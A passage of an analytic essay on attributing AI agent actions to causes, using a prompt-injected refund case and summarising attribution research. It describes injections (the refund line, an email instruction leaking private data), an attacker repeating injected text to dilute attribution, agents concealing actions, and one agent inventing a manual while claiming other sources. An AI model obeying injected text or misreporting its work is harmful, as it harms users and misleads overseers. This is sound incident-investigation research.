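The scale measures how much backup a factor had, not how important it was. If the shop's agent had retrieved ten separate memories, each enough to trigger a refund, the line's degree would fall from 1/2 to 1/11, but it would stay at 1/2 if the modeler treated the ten as a single variable. In the election example, Halpern grants that a voter who controls a block of eight votes might deserve more responsibility than one who controls three. He calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests alternatives, such as 1/2ᵏ or a weight for each variable.

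Under preemption, the degree also depends on which hypothetical scenarios the modeler allows. Suzy's throw has degree 1 if the modeler allows a scenario in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses. If the modeler rules that out because Billy's aim is perfect, the scenario must be one in which Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

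All of these definitions assume that the equations are deterministic. Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation are a better fit for an agent that samples its actions. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that, in a run where the factor was present and the outcome occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the factor. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that, in a run where both were absent, adding the factor would have produced the outcome.

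Each of these compares what happened in a run with what would have happened in the same run under another condition, and nobody observes both. Two assumptions make them calculable from ordinary frequencies. Exogeneity means that whatever determines whether the factor is present has no other connection with the outcome. An investigator who inserts and deletes the line satisfies this. Monotonicity means that adding the factor never prevents an outcome that would otherwise have occurred. If p₁ is the refund rate with the factor and p₀ the rate without it, then

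PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

With the memory present, the line's probability of necessity is (0.90 − 0.80)/0.90, or about 0.11. About one in nine of the refunds the agent issues after reading both texts would not have happened without the line. With the memory absent, the line's probability of sufficiency is (0.85 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.84. The same formulas give the other figures.

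| Factor | Necessity in the conditions of the actual run | Sufficiency with no other text prompting a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Injected line, I | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Memory, M | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Missing limit | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The missing limit ranks first for necessity and last for sufficiency. The refund could not have happened with the limit in force, but the missing limit alone almost never leads to a refund. The line was nearly dispensable in the actual run, but it would usually have been enough without the memory. Sufficiency reveals the line's influence because it sets aside the memory, which was the line's backup. The necessity column adds little to the counterfactual account's single removals, since 0.11 is the same 10-point drop divided by the 90% refund rate.

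Monotonicity is doubtful here, because an agent that recognises the injected line as an attack may refuse a refund it would otherwise have paid. Without that assumption, the replay rates only place the line's probability of necessity between 0.11 and 0.22. The upper figure assumes that every run that refuses without the line would have paid with it. Reusing the recorded random numbers, as Mahale does, would match individual runs with and without the line, but the result would then depend on how the software turns random numbers into words.

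### Two systems that apply the theory to agents

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, built software that grades responsibility when several agents, robots or people contribute to an accident. Each message carries its author's signature, cites the messages that prompted it, and states the effect that its author intended. A "production gate" discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which removes preempted backups before any counterfactual is calculated. The software then searches for causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and gives each one the grade

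1/(|X*| + |W*|),

where X* is the smallest set of factors that must change together and W* is the set held at its actual values. Finally, it replays the events without the supposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin. For order A-17, the line and the memory would have to change together and nothing need be held fixed, so each would get 1/2. Du and Chen prove that their causes match those of NESS as long as adding a factor never makes the outcome less likely.

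They tested the software on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver's mistake and the failure of an "aggregator" to catch it were joint causes, so any method that names one culprit would miss something. The researchers measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones:

- a language model reading the transcript: 0.589
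- changing one step at a time, as Shah and Bonagiri and colleagues do: 0.408
- Audita without its rules about each agent's duties: 0.408
- Audita with those rules and no access to the right answers: 0.159

The theory of causation alone did no better than changing single steps. The improvement came from the rules about duties, which add a judgment about who broke an obligation.

Du and Chen also wrote CulpaBench, a set of simulated incidents with structures taken from 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on its five main structures, but the correct answers use the same kind of grading, so this is mostly evidence that the software calculates its own definition correctly. A more informative test is a pair of cases whose records show the same two commands, though in one case a lockout stopped the second command from having any effect. Methods that read only the transcript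 must give both cases the same verdict, so they get one wrong. Audita separates them because it also checks what happened in the simulated factory. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language-model judges named someone every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

The exact search is slow. It took about a second with eight interacting candidates and a minute with fourteen, and a long agent run can contain many more.

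Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a design, not yet built in full, for investigating agents that may try to conceal what they did. It applies the modified definition's central idea to replays. Investigators hold some recorded events fixed, suppress the suspected cause, and measure whether the harm becomes less likely. This reveals a cause whose backup stayed idle, because investigators can keep the backup idle in the replay. It does not help when both factors acted, as in the version of order A-17 that involves no chance, because the refund still happens when the memory is held fixed.

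For those cases, Sardianos and colleagues compare the effect of removing everything with the sum of the separate effects. They designed the measure for groups of agents, but it works equally well for the two texts in the refund case. Removing both lowers the refund rate by 85 points, and removing each alone lowers it by 10 and 5, so

(85 − 10 − 5) / 85 ≈ 0.82.

A value near 1 means that the factors were decisive only in combination. An attacker raises the value by spreading a harmful act across many interchangeable agents, so that none is essential.

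The two papers disagree about the degree of responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues say that 1/(1 + k) no longer applies under the modified definition, since k counts variables moved away from their actual values and the modified definition moves none. Du and Chen instead count the members of the joint cause. Each paper is right about the quantity it uses. Du and Chen's degree equals Chockler and Halpern's older one in the simple models Du and Chen use, but for Suzy's throw, with Billy's miss held fixed, it would be 1/2 where the older degree can be 1. Audita avoids this discrepancy only because its gate discards Billy's throw first.

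### From many causes to a principal one

The missing limit ranks highest in most of these calculations, but other conditions tie with it, as they do on the counterfactual account. In a model with variables for the refund tool and the payment system, each has degree 1 and a probability of necessity of 1, and the injected line ranks below all of them. An investigator who wants one principal reason needs another rule to choose among the tied factors. Wright's own work separates whether something was a cause at all from whether it was a "proximate" cause, a distinction courts use to limit liability.

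People's judgments do not clearly support the numbers either. Halpern cites 2010 experiments in which people seemed to assign responsibility roughly as the formula does. He also cites later work suggesting that they consider how many ways there are to make a factor decisive. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure consistently matched human judgments.

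Mackie offered a way to shorten the list. He argued that every causal question has a "causal field", a range of cases, and that the cause must distinguish the cases in that range with the outcome from those without it. Radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but not why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not. If the field is this agent's conversations with customers, the tool, the payment system and the missing limit are the same throughout, so they cannot be the cause. That leaves the line and the memory. Both were present and either alone was enough, so neither is the cause under Mackie's test.

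## The contrastive account: the answer depends on the question

Mackie shortened the list of causes by choosing a range of cases and asking what distinguishes those in which the outcome occurred. Defenders of the contrastive account build that comparison into the question. They hold that "Why did the agent issue the refund?" is incomplete, and the refund has no principal reason, until someone specifies an alternative, which philosophers call the foil. The principal reason is then whatever made the difference between the refund and the foil.

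### Why this rather than that

Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known early statement of the idea in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that an explanation answers a why-question, which consists of a fact, a set of alternatives to it, and a relation that settles what kind of answer is relevant. The same sentence can therefore express several questions. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism* (2012), uses the example of why John kissed Mary. "Because he is bold" may be a good answer if we wonder why he kissed her rather than just waving goodnight, but it doesn't help if we wonder why he kissed Mary rather than Billy.

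Peter Lipton used contrasts to decide which causes explain an event. Every event has a long causal history, most of which explains nothing in a given conversation. *What Good Is an Explanation?* gives the example of students who cite the Big Bang to excuse their late essays. Lipton introduced his rule, the difference condition, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India had a famine when other countries with droughts did not, but the Indian government's failure to store food might.

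Lewis had a different rule. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative. His example was a trip to Monash University rather than Oxford, which he explained by Monash's invitation. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asks what follows if Oxford had invited him too. Monash's invitation would still have caused the trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test, but it no longer explains the choice. Similarly, if an agent reads one injected instruction to pay a refund and another to send a voucher, the refund instruction does not explain why it paid a refund rather than sending a voucher.

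Lipton called the difference condition too simple. It needs a definition of "counterpart", and it gives no guidance when several things differ, as they nearly always do. It also works best with two cases that both happened. Lipton thought that we compare a sick man with a healthy one because we cannot compare him with himself as he would have been without the disease. We can come close to that comparison with an agent by replaying the same run, but the replays may not explain the outcome. Given both the injected line and the memory, the agent in order A-17 refuses in 10% of replays, and those replays begin from the same context as the actual run. Only the random draws differ, so nothing in the context explains why this run ended in a refund and those did not.

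Jonathan Schaffer extended the use of contrasts from explanation to causation in *Contrastive Causation* (2005). On his theory, a causal claim has four parts: c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. Suppose a railway switch can send a train to a broken track, a slow local track or a fast express track, and someone sets it to local. Setting it to local rather than broken caused the passengers to arrive rather than crash. Setting it to local rather than express didn't cause them to arrive rather than crash, since they would have arrived either way, but it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

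Lewis and Mackie explain such differences by how conversation works, since some true causal claims are not worth making. Schaffer replies that people deny the unwanted claims outright. Forest rangers say that oxygen did not cause a fire, whereas nobody denies that the earth is round just because that fact is irrelevant. If Schaffer is right, a denial in an incident report that the missing limit caused the refund could be true as an answer to one question and false as an answer to another. On Lewis and Mackie's view, the denial is false if the missing limit was a cause at all. Schaffer does not consider these arguments decisive, and admits to having no satisfactory account of how a listener works out both contrasts from an ordinary sentence.

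### Four questions about order A-17

To compare the refund with several alternatives, we also need to suppose that the customer's message gave the order number, the order lookup returned a price of $240, and the agent asks a manager for approval whenever the tool blocks a payment.

| Question | Comparison | Factor that makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Why a refund rather than a refusal? | Ordinary conversations in which the agent refused | The injected line and the memory together |
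| Why order A-17 rather than another? | The same conversation with a refund for a different order | The order number in the customer's message |
| Why $240 rather than less? | A smaller refund for the same order | The price that the lookup returned |
| Why without approval rather than with it? | The same refund after a manager approved it | The tool's missing limit |

The customer's order number played little part in the earlier accounts because nobody was asking about the choice of order. The missing limit ranked highest on both the counterfactual and the necessity accounts, but it does not explain why the agent paid rather than refused, because the agent had the same tool with the same missing limit in the conversations where it refused. The payment system is ruled out for the same reason, which removes many of the ties that were a problem for the earlier accounts.

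A comparison can still leave two candidate reasons tied. An ordinary refusal lacks both the injected line and the retrieved memory, so comparing the run with it cannot show which of them made the difference. We can isolate the line by comparing the run with a refusal in which the agent retrieved the memory but read no injected line. The question about approval has a similar problem, because either a limit or a second agent that sent every large refund to a manager would have made the difference. To choose the missing limit as the reason, an investigator has to appeal to something other than contrast, such as what the shop was supposed to have in place.

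### How contrast came into AI research

Most current work on contrastive explanation in AI goes back to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the review started a new line of inquiry in machine learning and human-computer interaction. Miller reported that people ask only for contrastive explanations, because a complete account of an event's causes is too much to take in. Miller also borrowed Lipton's practical argument that someone answering a contrastive question only has to find the difference between two cases, without knowing every cause of either.

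Researchers in AI had asked contrastive questions before, but Miller complained that they mostly answered them with two complete explanations, one for each outcome, and left the reader to find the difference. *Explainable AI* (2017), a companion paper by Miller and co-authors, describes a harder problem. People usually ask just "Why P?" and leave the foil unstated. It is often whatever they had expected to happen, and software that answers them has to guess the foil.

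*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could handle them if they were. Miller's evidence concerns what people ask for and find useful. It is a good reason to give investigators contrastive answers, but it does not settle this dispute or show whether an action lacks a principal reason until someone names a foil.

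### Attribution that starts from an auditor's question

In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents. They object to benchmarks that assign each action a single primary component, because one action can involve several decisions with different origins. In their example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent used the cancellation tool, but the reservation number came from the customer's earlier request.

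The task therefore has three inputs: the history before the action, the action, and an auditor's question in ordinary language. The software must find the source, the step where the basis for the aspect of the action the auditor asked about first took effect. It must then list, in order, the later steps that carried this basis to the action. All other steps count as irrelevant to this question, though they might matter to another.

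To test this, Liu and colleagues built A³Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about recorded runs by two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B. The questions fall into four almost equal groups:

- policy basis: which rule governed the action
- parameter provenance: where a value used in the action came from
- failure propagation: how an earlier failure led to the action
- unsafe behaviour: what led the agent to do something harmful, such as obeying an injected instruction

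These kinds of questions correspond more closely to van Fraassen's relevance relation than to a foil. The method supplies the foil by using a template to turn each question into an alternative action. If the auditor asks where a value came from, the alternative is to act without committing to that value. For a question about policy, the alternative is to wait and continue meeting the policy's requirements. For a question about a failure, it is a corrected action that avoids the failure.

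A small open model then reads the history and chooses between the real action and the alternative, labelled A and B. The software swaps the labels, repeats the choice and averages the results:

J = ½(M₁ + M₂)

Each M is the model's score for the real action minus its score for the alternative, under one order of the labels. The software next calculates how sensitive J is to each token in the history. Call this aᵢ for token i. Sensitivity alone can favour words that affect the choice but have little to do with the question, so the software gives extra weight to tokens that resemble the question's own words:

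wᵢ = aᵢ · exp(Rᵢ / T)

Here Rᵢ measures the resemblance and T is a constant that controls how much it counts. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of the number of tokens, which keeps long steps from scoring highest just because they are long.

In the most informative experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the run and the action fixed and changed only the question. They used 40 runs in which two valid questions had different sources, and measured how well the software ranked the source for the original question. A question scored 1 if that source came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score, called the mean reciprocal rank, was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague question about "the source" of the action, and 0.355 with a question about a different relation. When judged against its own correct source, the question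 about a different relation scored 0.695, so the software was responding to the new question rather than ranking sources less accurately overall.

A stricter version used only questions about parameter provenance and changed only which value the question asked about. The score was 0.515 for the original question. It fell to 0.228 for a question that named no value, nearly as low as the 0.180 for a question about another value.

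The complete system combines three small models. If they agree on the source, it accepts their answer. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their leading candidates. On 1,041 questions not used in tuning, the system found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best frontier model tested. However, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models. Results also differed greatly between types of question.

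| Type of question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Parameter provenance | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Failure propagation | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Someone who asked this system why the refund was $240 might well get a wrong answer. In 73.3% of its errors about where a value came from, the system chose a later step that repeated the value instead of the step that introduced it. For order A-17, it could choose the agent's reasoning, which repeated the price, instead of the lookup. The system can only choose among recorded steps, so it could not answer the question about approval by citing the missing limit unless the history showed that the limit was missing.

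Stating the question does not remove all disagreement either. At least one of the two reviewers who checked A³Bench questioned the source in 246 of the 1,396 cases, and each time another source was plausible. Liu and colleagues define the task to allow several correct sources, which would cover the refund if the line and the memory jointly explain it. The benchmark does not test this, because each of its questions has exactly one correct source by design.

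Liu and colleagues warn that their traces describe evidence in the visible history, and do not establish causal mechanisms inside the model that acted or assign responsibility to anyone. Their method strongly supports this warning, because the small models that rank the sources are usually not the model that acted. They don't need to behave like it to rank well, since some models that seldom reproduced the recorded actions ranked the sources better than models that reproduced them more often. The rankings seem to reflect what in the history would support the action, which may differ from what led the agent to act.

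### Contrasts between single tokens

Researchers with access to the acting model can look inside it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, compare the wrong token that a model produced with a correct one that it could have produced. Their starting point is the difference between the two tokens' scores,

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(correct token).

They then trace this difference back through the model's layers and divide it among the tokens of the input. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote a comma where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. The word "commas" in the request counted against the comma in the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in the smaller model. Underweighting a relevant part of the input in this way was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks in the study.

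Finding a suitable contrast was often difficult. Tan and colleagues required that substituting the correct token lead to a correct result, and that the model clearly prefer the wrong one. Only 17.0% of 300 failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of long agent tasks, met both conditions, compared with about 20% for both instruction following and programming, and 40.7% for mathematics. A substantial share of the usable mathematics cases remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue the value of 1.0175²⁰ after "1.4" and chose 0 instead of 1, but the contributions of the input tokens did not reveal how the calculation had gone wrong.

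An agent's decision to pay a refund may build up over several sentences of reasoning, each making the next more likely, rather than depend on any single token. Tan and colleagues recommend extending the method to contrasts between phrases or whole steps, which would suit such cases better. The largest models they studied had only about eight billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well their findings apply to frontier models.

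### Whoever asks the question

If the answer depends on the question, whoever frames the question has a lot of control over the answer. The company that supplied the shop's memory software could ask why the agent paid for order A-17 when it refused another customer whose conversation included the same memory. Because the memory is the same in both conversations, it can't explain the difference, and the company could attribute the payment to the injected line. The question is fair, but it hides that the agent pays in 80% of conversations with the memory alone. Someone responsible for filtering messages could instead compare two conversations that both contained an injected line, and blame the memory.

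A contrastivist can reply that every account involves such choices, and this one at least makes them visible. On the necessity account, the same company could rule out the memory as the reason by adding a variable called "ByMemory" to a set of equations, which few readers would notice. On the contrastive account, anyone can read and challenge the contrast "rather than a refusal in a conversation with the same memory". Schaffer adds that the choice of contrasts may be as capricious as Mill thought, but once we know the contrasts, we can predict what counts as the cause. Two investigators with different answers can then find out whether they disagree about the facts or have just asked different questions.

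I find no way to make this reply work, however, if the foil gets lost.

A summary that names only the injected line looks complete, even though it omits the comparison behind it. Software can mislead in the same way, because Liu and colleagues' system still produces a full ranking when the question is vague. An incident report would have to state the foil alongside the reason, and preferably give the answers for several foils. Someone would still have to decide which question matters most, and the contrastive account has no rule for that.

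### Contrast within the counterfactual test

The contrastive account still needs the counterfactual test. Without a way to work out what would have happened otherwise, an investigator can list the differences between two cases but cannot tell which mattered. Schaffer combines contrast with the counterfactual test in a rough rule: c rather than c* caused e rather than e* if e* would have occurred had c* occurred. Woodward's formula already compares two specific values of the cause, and Schaffer's rule also requires a specific alternative to the effect.

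An investigator replaying the run therefore has to record how often the agent takes each alternative action, as well as how often the unapproved refund disappears. When the tool enforces the $100 limit, the agent issues the unapproved refund in 0% of runs. If it instead asks a manager, who approves the payment, the missing limit explains why the original refund went through without approval rather than with it. If it instead refuses the customer, the missing limit explains why the agent paid rather than not paying, but not why it paid without approval rather than with it, because enforcing the limit would not have produced an approved refund.

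The token study includes a version of this check. Tan and colleagues require that the correct token lead to a correct result, so the alternative they compare with would have changed the outcome.

The combined test still depends on what is left unchanged. Suppose the agent refuses in every run where it doesn't pay the refund. Replacing only the injected line then seldom leads to a refusal, because the memory is still there, but replacing both texts nearly always does. So "the line and the memory, rather than neither" explains why the agent paid rather than refused much better than either text does alone.

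## The attribution account: the factor with the largest share

If the injected line and the memory together explain why the agent paid, then on the attribution account, the main question is how much each contributed. Contribution is a matter of degree, so an investigator gives each candidate factor an attribution score for its share in the outcome, and the factor with the highest score is the principal reason. US lenders can use a related scoring rule to choose which reasons to give applicants they turn down.

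The line and the memory back each other up, so their effects overlap, and anyone who assigns shares has to decide how to divide the overlap.

### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the original setting as a group of players who share the cost of a service. Let the players join one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change that occurs when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

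φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, v(S) is the outcome when only the players in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out player i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

For order A-17, the players are the injected line and the memory, and the outcome is the refund rate. There are only two orders.

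| Order of joining | Credit to the line, I | Credit to the memory, M |
|---|---|---|
| Line first | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| Memory first | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The two shares sum to 0.85, which is how much the refund rate falls when both texts are removed. Removing only the line lowered the rate by just 0.10, and removing only the memory lowered it by 0.05. Each of these drops is the credit a text gets when it is added last, when the other text already makes a refund likely.

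Four properties, or axioms, make the Shapley value attractive:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole effect.
- Symmetry: two factors that play exactly the same part get equal shares.
- Dummy: a factor that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- Linearity: if an outcome is the sum of two others, each factor's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that no other rule has all these properties, although it uses anonymity, a closely related condition, instead of symmetry. Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore use this formula.

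But the axioms make more sense for sharing a bill than for explaining an action. Alone, the line adds 0.80 to the refund rate and the memory adds 0.75. These total 1.55, which is 0.70 more than their joint effect of 0.85. The Shapley value deducts half of this overlap from each. That is fair to people who have to pay, but nothing in the replays shows that the overlap belongs equally to both texts. Deducting all of it from the memory would leave 0.80 for the line and 0.05 for the memory, which also add up to 0.85.

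### A failure that needs two steps

Testing one factor at a time can also overstate each factor's share. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so each looks fully responsible, and their shares add up to about 200%. If an investigator instead tests each step while resampling the other, neither seems to matter much.

Shah added Shapley values to the Causal Agent Replay software for such cases. In an artificial three-step run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the software gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third a score near zero. The scores summed to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. That total is consistent with each of the two steps going wrong in 30% of redraws (1 − 0.3² = 0.91), in which case each step's exact share would be 0.455. When steps in the same run were resampled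 one at a time, their effects added up to more than the total.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation for long runs because each extra step doubles the number of combinations to test. Shah's software instead samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse. It also runs the agent again whenever a combination recurs, since reusing the earlier result would make the margins of error look too small.

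The scores of 0.44 and 0.45 are close to the 0.45 and 0.40 for order A-17, but the two cases need different repairs. In Shah's example, fixing either step prevents the failure, whereas in the refund case, fixing only one factor achieves little because the other still prompts a refund. A developer could not distinguish the cases from the Shapley values alone and would need the rates for the separate combinations, which the software used to calculate the scores.

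### Scores from the likelihood of an action

Qian and colleagues use a cheaper method that does not run the agent again. It reveals the recorded history to the model one component at a time and calculates how likely the model is to produce the recorded action after each one. A component's score is the gain in log-likelihood when it appears:

gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

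The method then looks inside the highest-scoring components for the sentences that mattered. Each sentence gets two scores. "Drop" is how much the action's log-likelihood falls when someone removes the sentence, and "Hold" compares the log-likelihood given that sentence alone with the log-likelihood given the full context:

Drop = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without the sentence)

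Hold = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | context)

The final score is Drop plus Hold. The full-context term cancels, leaving the log-likelihood given the sentence alone minus the log-likelihood given everything else. The score therefore ranks sentences but does not measure their shares. If we treat the line and the memory as sentences and use the refund rates as likelihoods, the line scores log(0.85/0.80), or about 0.06, and the memory scores about −0.06. The negative score is misleading because the memory alone raises the refund rate from 5% to 80%.

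Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model. They wrote seven of the tasks and took the eighth from an existing benchmark. Four runs were ordinary and four went wrong.

| What the agent did | Where the method placed the main influence |
|---|---|
| Recommended a $1,000 chair, despite instructions to be frugal | The user's report that an expensive laptop had paid off |
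| Moved a delivery to the garage | Updated memory entries about heavy rain and high risk |
| Suggested gentle exercise, despite its role as a tough trainer | Its own earlier reply about the user's knee injury |
| Sent private address data to a stranger | An instruction hidden in an email |
| Answered questions about a document | The user's questions, followed by the document |
| Gave "Belarus" as the answer to a search task, wrongly | An early search result containing the word "Belarusian" |
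| Invented a manual after failing to find the source | Details in the user's own request |
| Added up the costs in a file correctly | The rows of figures in the file |

These results are plausible, and the invented manual shows how the scores can be useful. The agent claimed to have used "alternative sources", but the scores pointed to the user's request.

In a quantitative test, five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed most to each action, and the researchers counted only sentences that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was among them 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out scoring, which removes one sentence at a time, and ContextCite, which removes random groups of sentences and fits a simple formula to the results. Both percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the gap may come from only two items. The test also left out the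 sentences that people disagreed about, which are probably the hardest, and it did not check whether the method had found the right component to begin with.

The component scores also depend heavily on the order in which factors appear. If the agent handling order A-17 reads the line before it retrieves the memory, the line scores log(0.85/0.05), about 2.83, and the memory only 0.06. If it retrieves the memory first, the memory scores 2.77 and the line 0.12. The method in effect credits the first factor with the whole overlap. Qian and colleagues argue that attribution should respect the order of events, which makes sense when an early step leads to a later one. But when the agent decides on the refund, both texts are in its context, and the one it read first didn't necessarily have more influence.

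### One primary component per run

Chen, Sun and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested the same kind of score on many more runs in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They assembled 1,351 trajectories in which agents carried out a task as intended (409), did something unsafe (532) or refused an unsafe request (410). Each trajectory has exactly one "primary attribution" label, which marks the root cause of the behaviour. Some unsafe trajectories also have an ordered chain of other components that passed the influence along or helped to carry out the action.

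Chen and colleagues give three reasons for allowing only one primary component. A single component provides a clear target for methods that look for root causes. An unordered list of causes would not separate the component that most directly determined the behaviour from those that supplied context or carried out intermediate steps. Letting annotators name several equal causes would also make their labels more ambiguous and less consistent.

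They then tried two simple methods. The incremental method follows Qian and colleagues' component scores. The leave-one-out method removes each component in turn from the full history and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled component first.

| Behaviour | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Task carried out as intended | 62.1% | 37.2% |
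| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The incremental method did better than leave-one-out on intended tasks and much worse on the rest. This may be partly because later reasoning and tool results often repeat the content of the user's request. The request makes the intended action more likely as soon as it appears, but removing it alone changes little because the repeated content remains. Both methods also benefited from 117 easy tasks in which the action came straight after the user's request, with only two components to choose from. Without those tasks, the success rates on intended tasks fall to 46.9% for the incremental method and 12.0% for leave-one-out.

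Distance also made the other behaviours harder to explain. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled component first 85.2% of the time when it came immediately before an unsafe action, but 36.8% of the time when other components came between them. These scores are least reliable on long runs, where an investigator is most likely to need help.

### Gradients and circuits

A gradient measures how quickly a model's output would change if an input changed slightly, so gradient methods don't need to remove anything. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every token. Liu and colleagues needed two ordinary passes and one backward pass per question, whereas methods that removed parts of the history needed 41 to 64 ordinary passes.

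A simple gradient has the same trouble with backups as a single removal. The refund rates fit the formula

p(i, m) = 0.05 + 0.80i + 0.75m − 0.70im,

where i and m run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). In the actual run both equal 1, and the gradients there are 0.10 for the line and 0.05 for the memory, exactly the single-removal effects. *Integrated gradients* is a method that starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

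IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Moving from neither text to both gives 0.45 for the line and 0.40 for the memory, the same as their Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that integrated gradients extend a related cost-sharing rule, though integrated gradients and Shapley values do not agree for every formula.

Other researchers look for a circuit, a group of connected parts inside the network that produces a behaviour. They may first use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. According to Chaduvula and colleagues, this work goes deeper than scoring inputs but still explains behaviour at a single inference step. Explaining the refund would require connecting many such steps, including those in which the agent retrieved the memory and looked up the order.

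### Different baselines and units

Every attribution score compares what happened with some baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the ranking. So far, the baseline in the refund case has been the agent without the memory. Suppose the investigator instead replaces the memory with a reminder that large refunds need approval, and the agent then pays in 1% of runs without the line and 30% with it. The Shapley values become 0.195 for the line and 0.695 for the memory, so the memory is now the principal reason. Both baselines are reasonable, because an investigator might want to know the effect of either deleting the memory or correcting it.

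Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that such choices make the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" in practice, because the theorem applies only after someone has decided what v(S) means. Some versions replace absent features with averages from similar past cases. In their example of a model that predicts the progress of diabetes, seven of the ten features had no effect on the predictions, yet this approach gave them nonzero scores because they were correlated with features that did. An investigator who scored order A-17 from old logs could make the same mistake. If upset customers' messages often contained injected lines, the customer's distress would get a share of the credit even if it never affected a refund.

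The most important feature can also change depending on whether a score explains a probability, its log-odds or a yes-or-no decision, as Kumar and Chandran (2021) report in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*. In the refund case, if we count each condition as a "yes" when the agent pays in most runs, the line and the memory tie at 0.5.

The ranking also depends on how the log is divided into factors. Chen and colleagues count a tool call and its result as one component, while Qian and colleagues count them separately. *SCAR* (2025), which applies Shapley values to text, calls the choice of units crucial and uses grammatical phrases. Depending on the units, an attacker can make injected text look less important by repeating it. Suppose an attacker writes the demand for a refund three times, and one copy has the same effect as all three. Treated as one factor, the copies score 0.45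 and the memory scores 0.40. Treated separately, each copy scores about 0.21, and the memory ranks first with 0.225.

The list of candidates has a similar effect. If the investigator adds the missing limit to the list and compares it with an enforced limit, the missing limit scores 0.59, the line 0.17 and the memory 0.14, even though the agent and the replay results are the same as before.

It is less clear how often such choices change the ranking in practice. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied SHAP, widely used software that estimates Shapley values for a model's inputs. Grouping ages into twelve ranges moved age from first to fifth place in the explanation of one prediction, although the model was unchanged. A lender could exploit this to hide age discrimination. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation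 Changes Local Explanations*, tried several groupings of age with another model and 120 people. Age's score changed by more than random noise in all six tests, but the rankings barely changed, and the same three features typically ranked highest. Both studies used tables of personal data, where the features are much easier to separate than the parts of an agent's log.

### Near-ties and single labels

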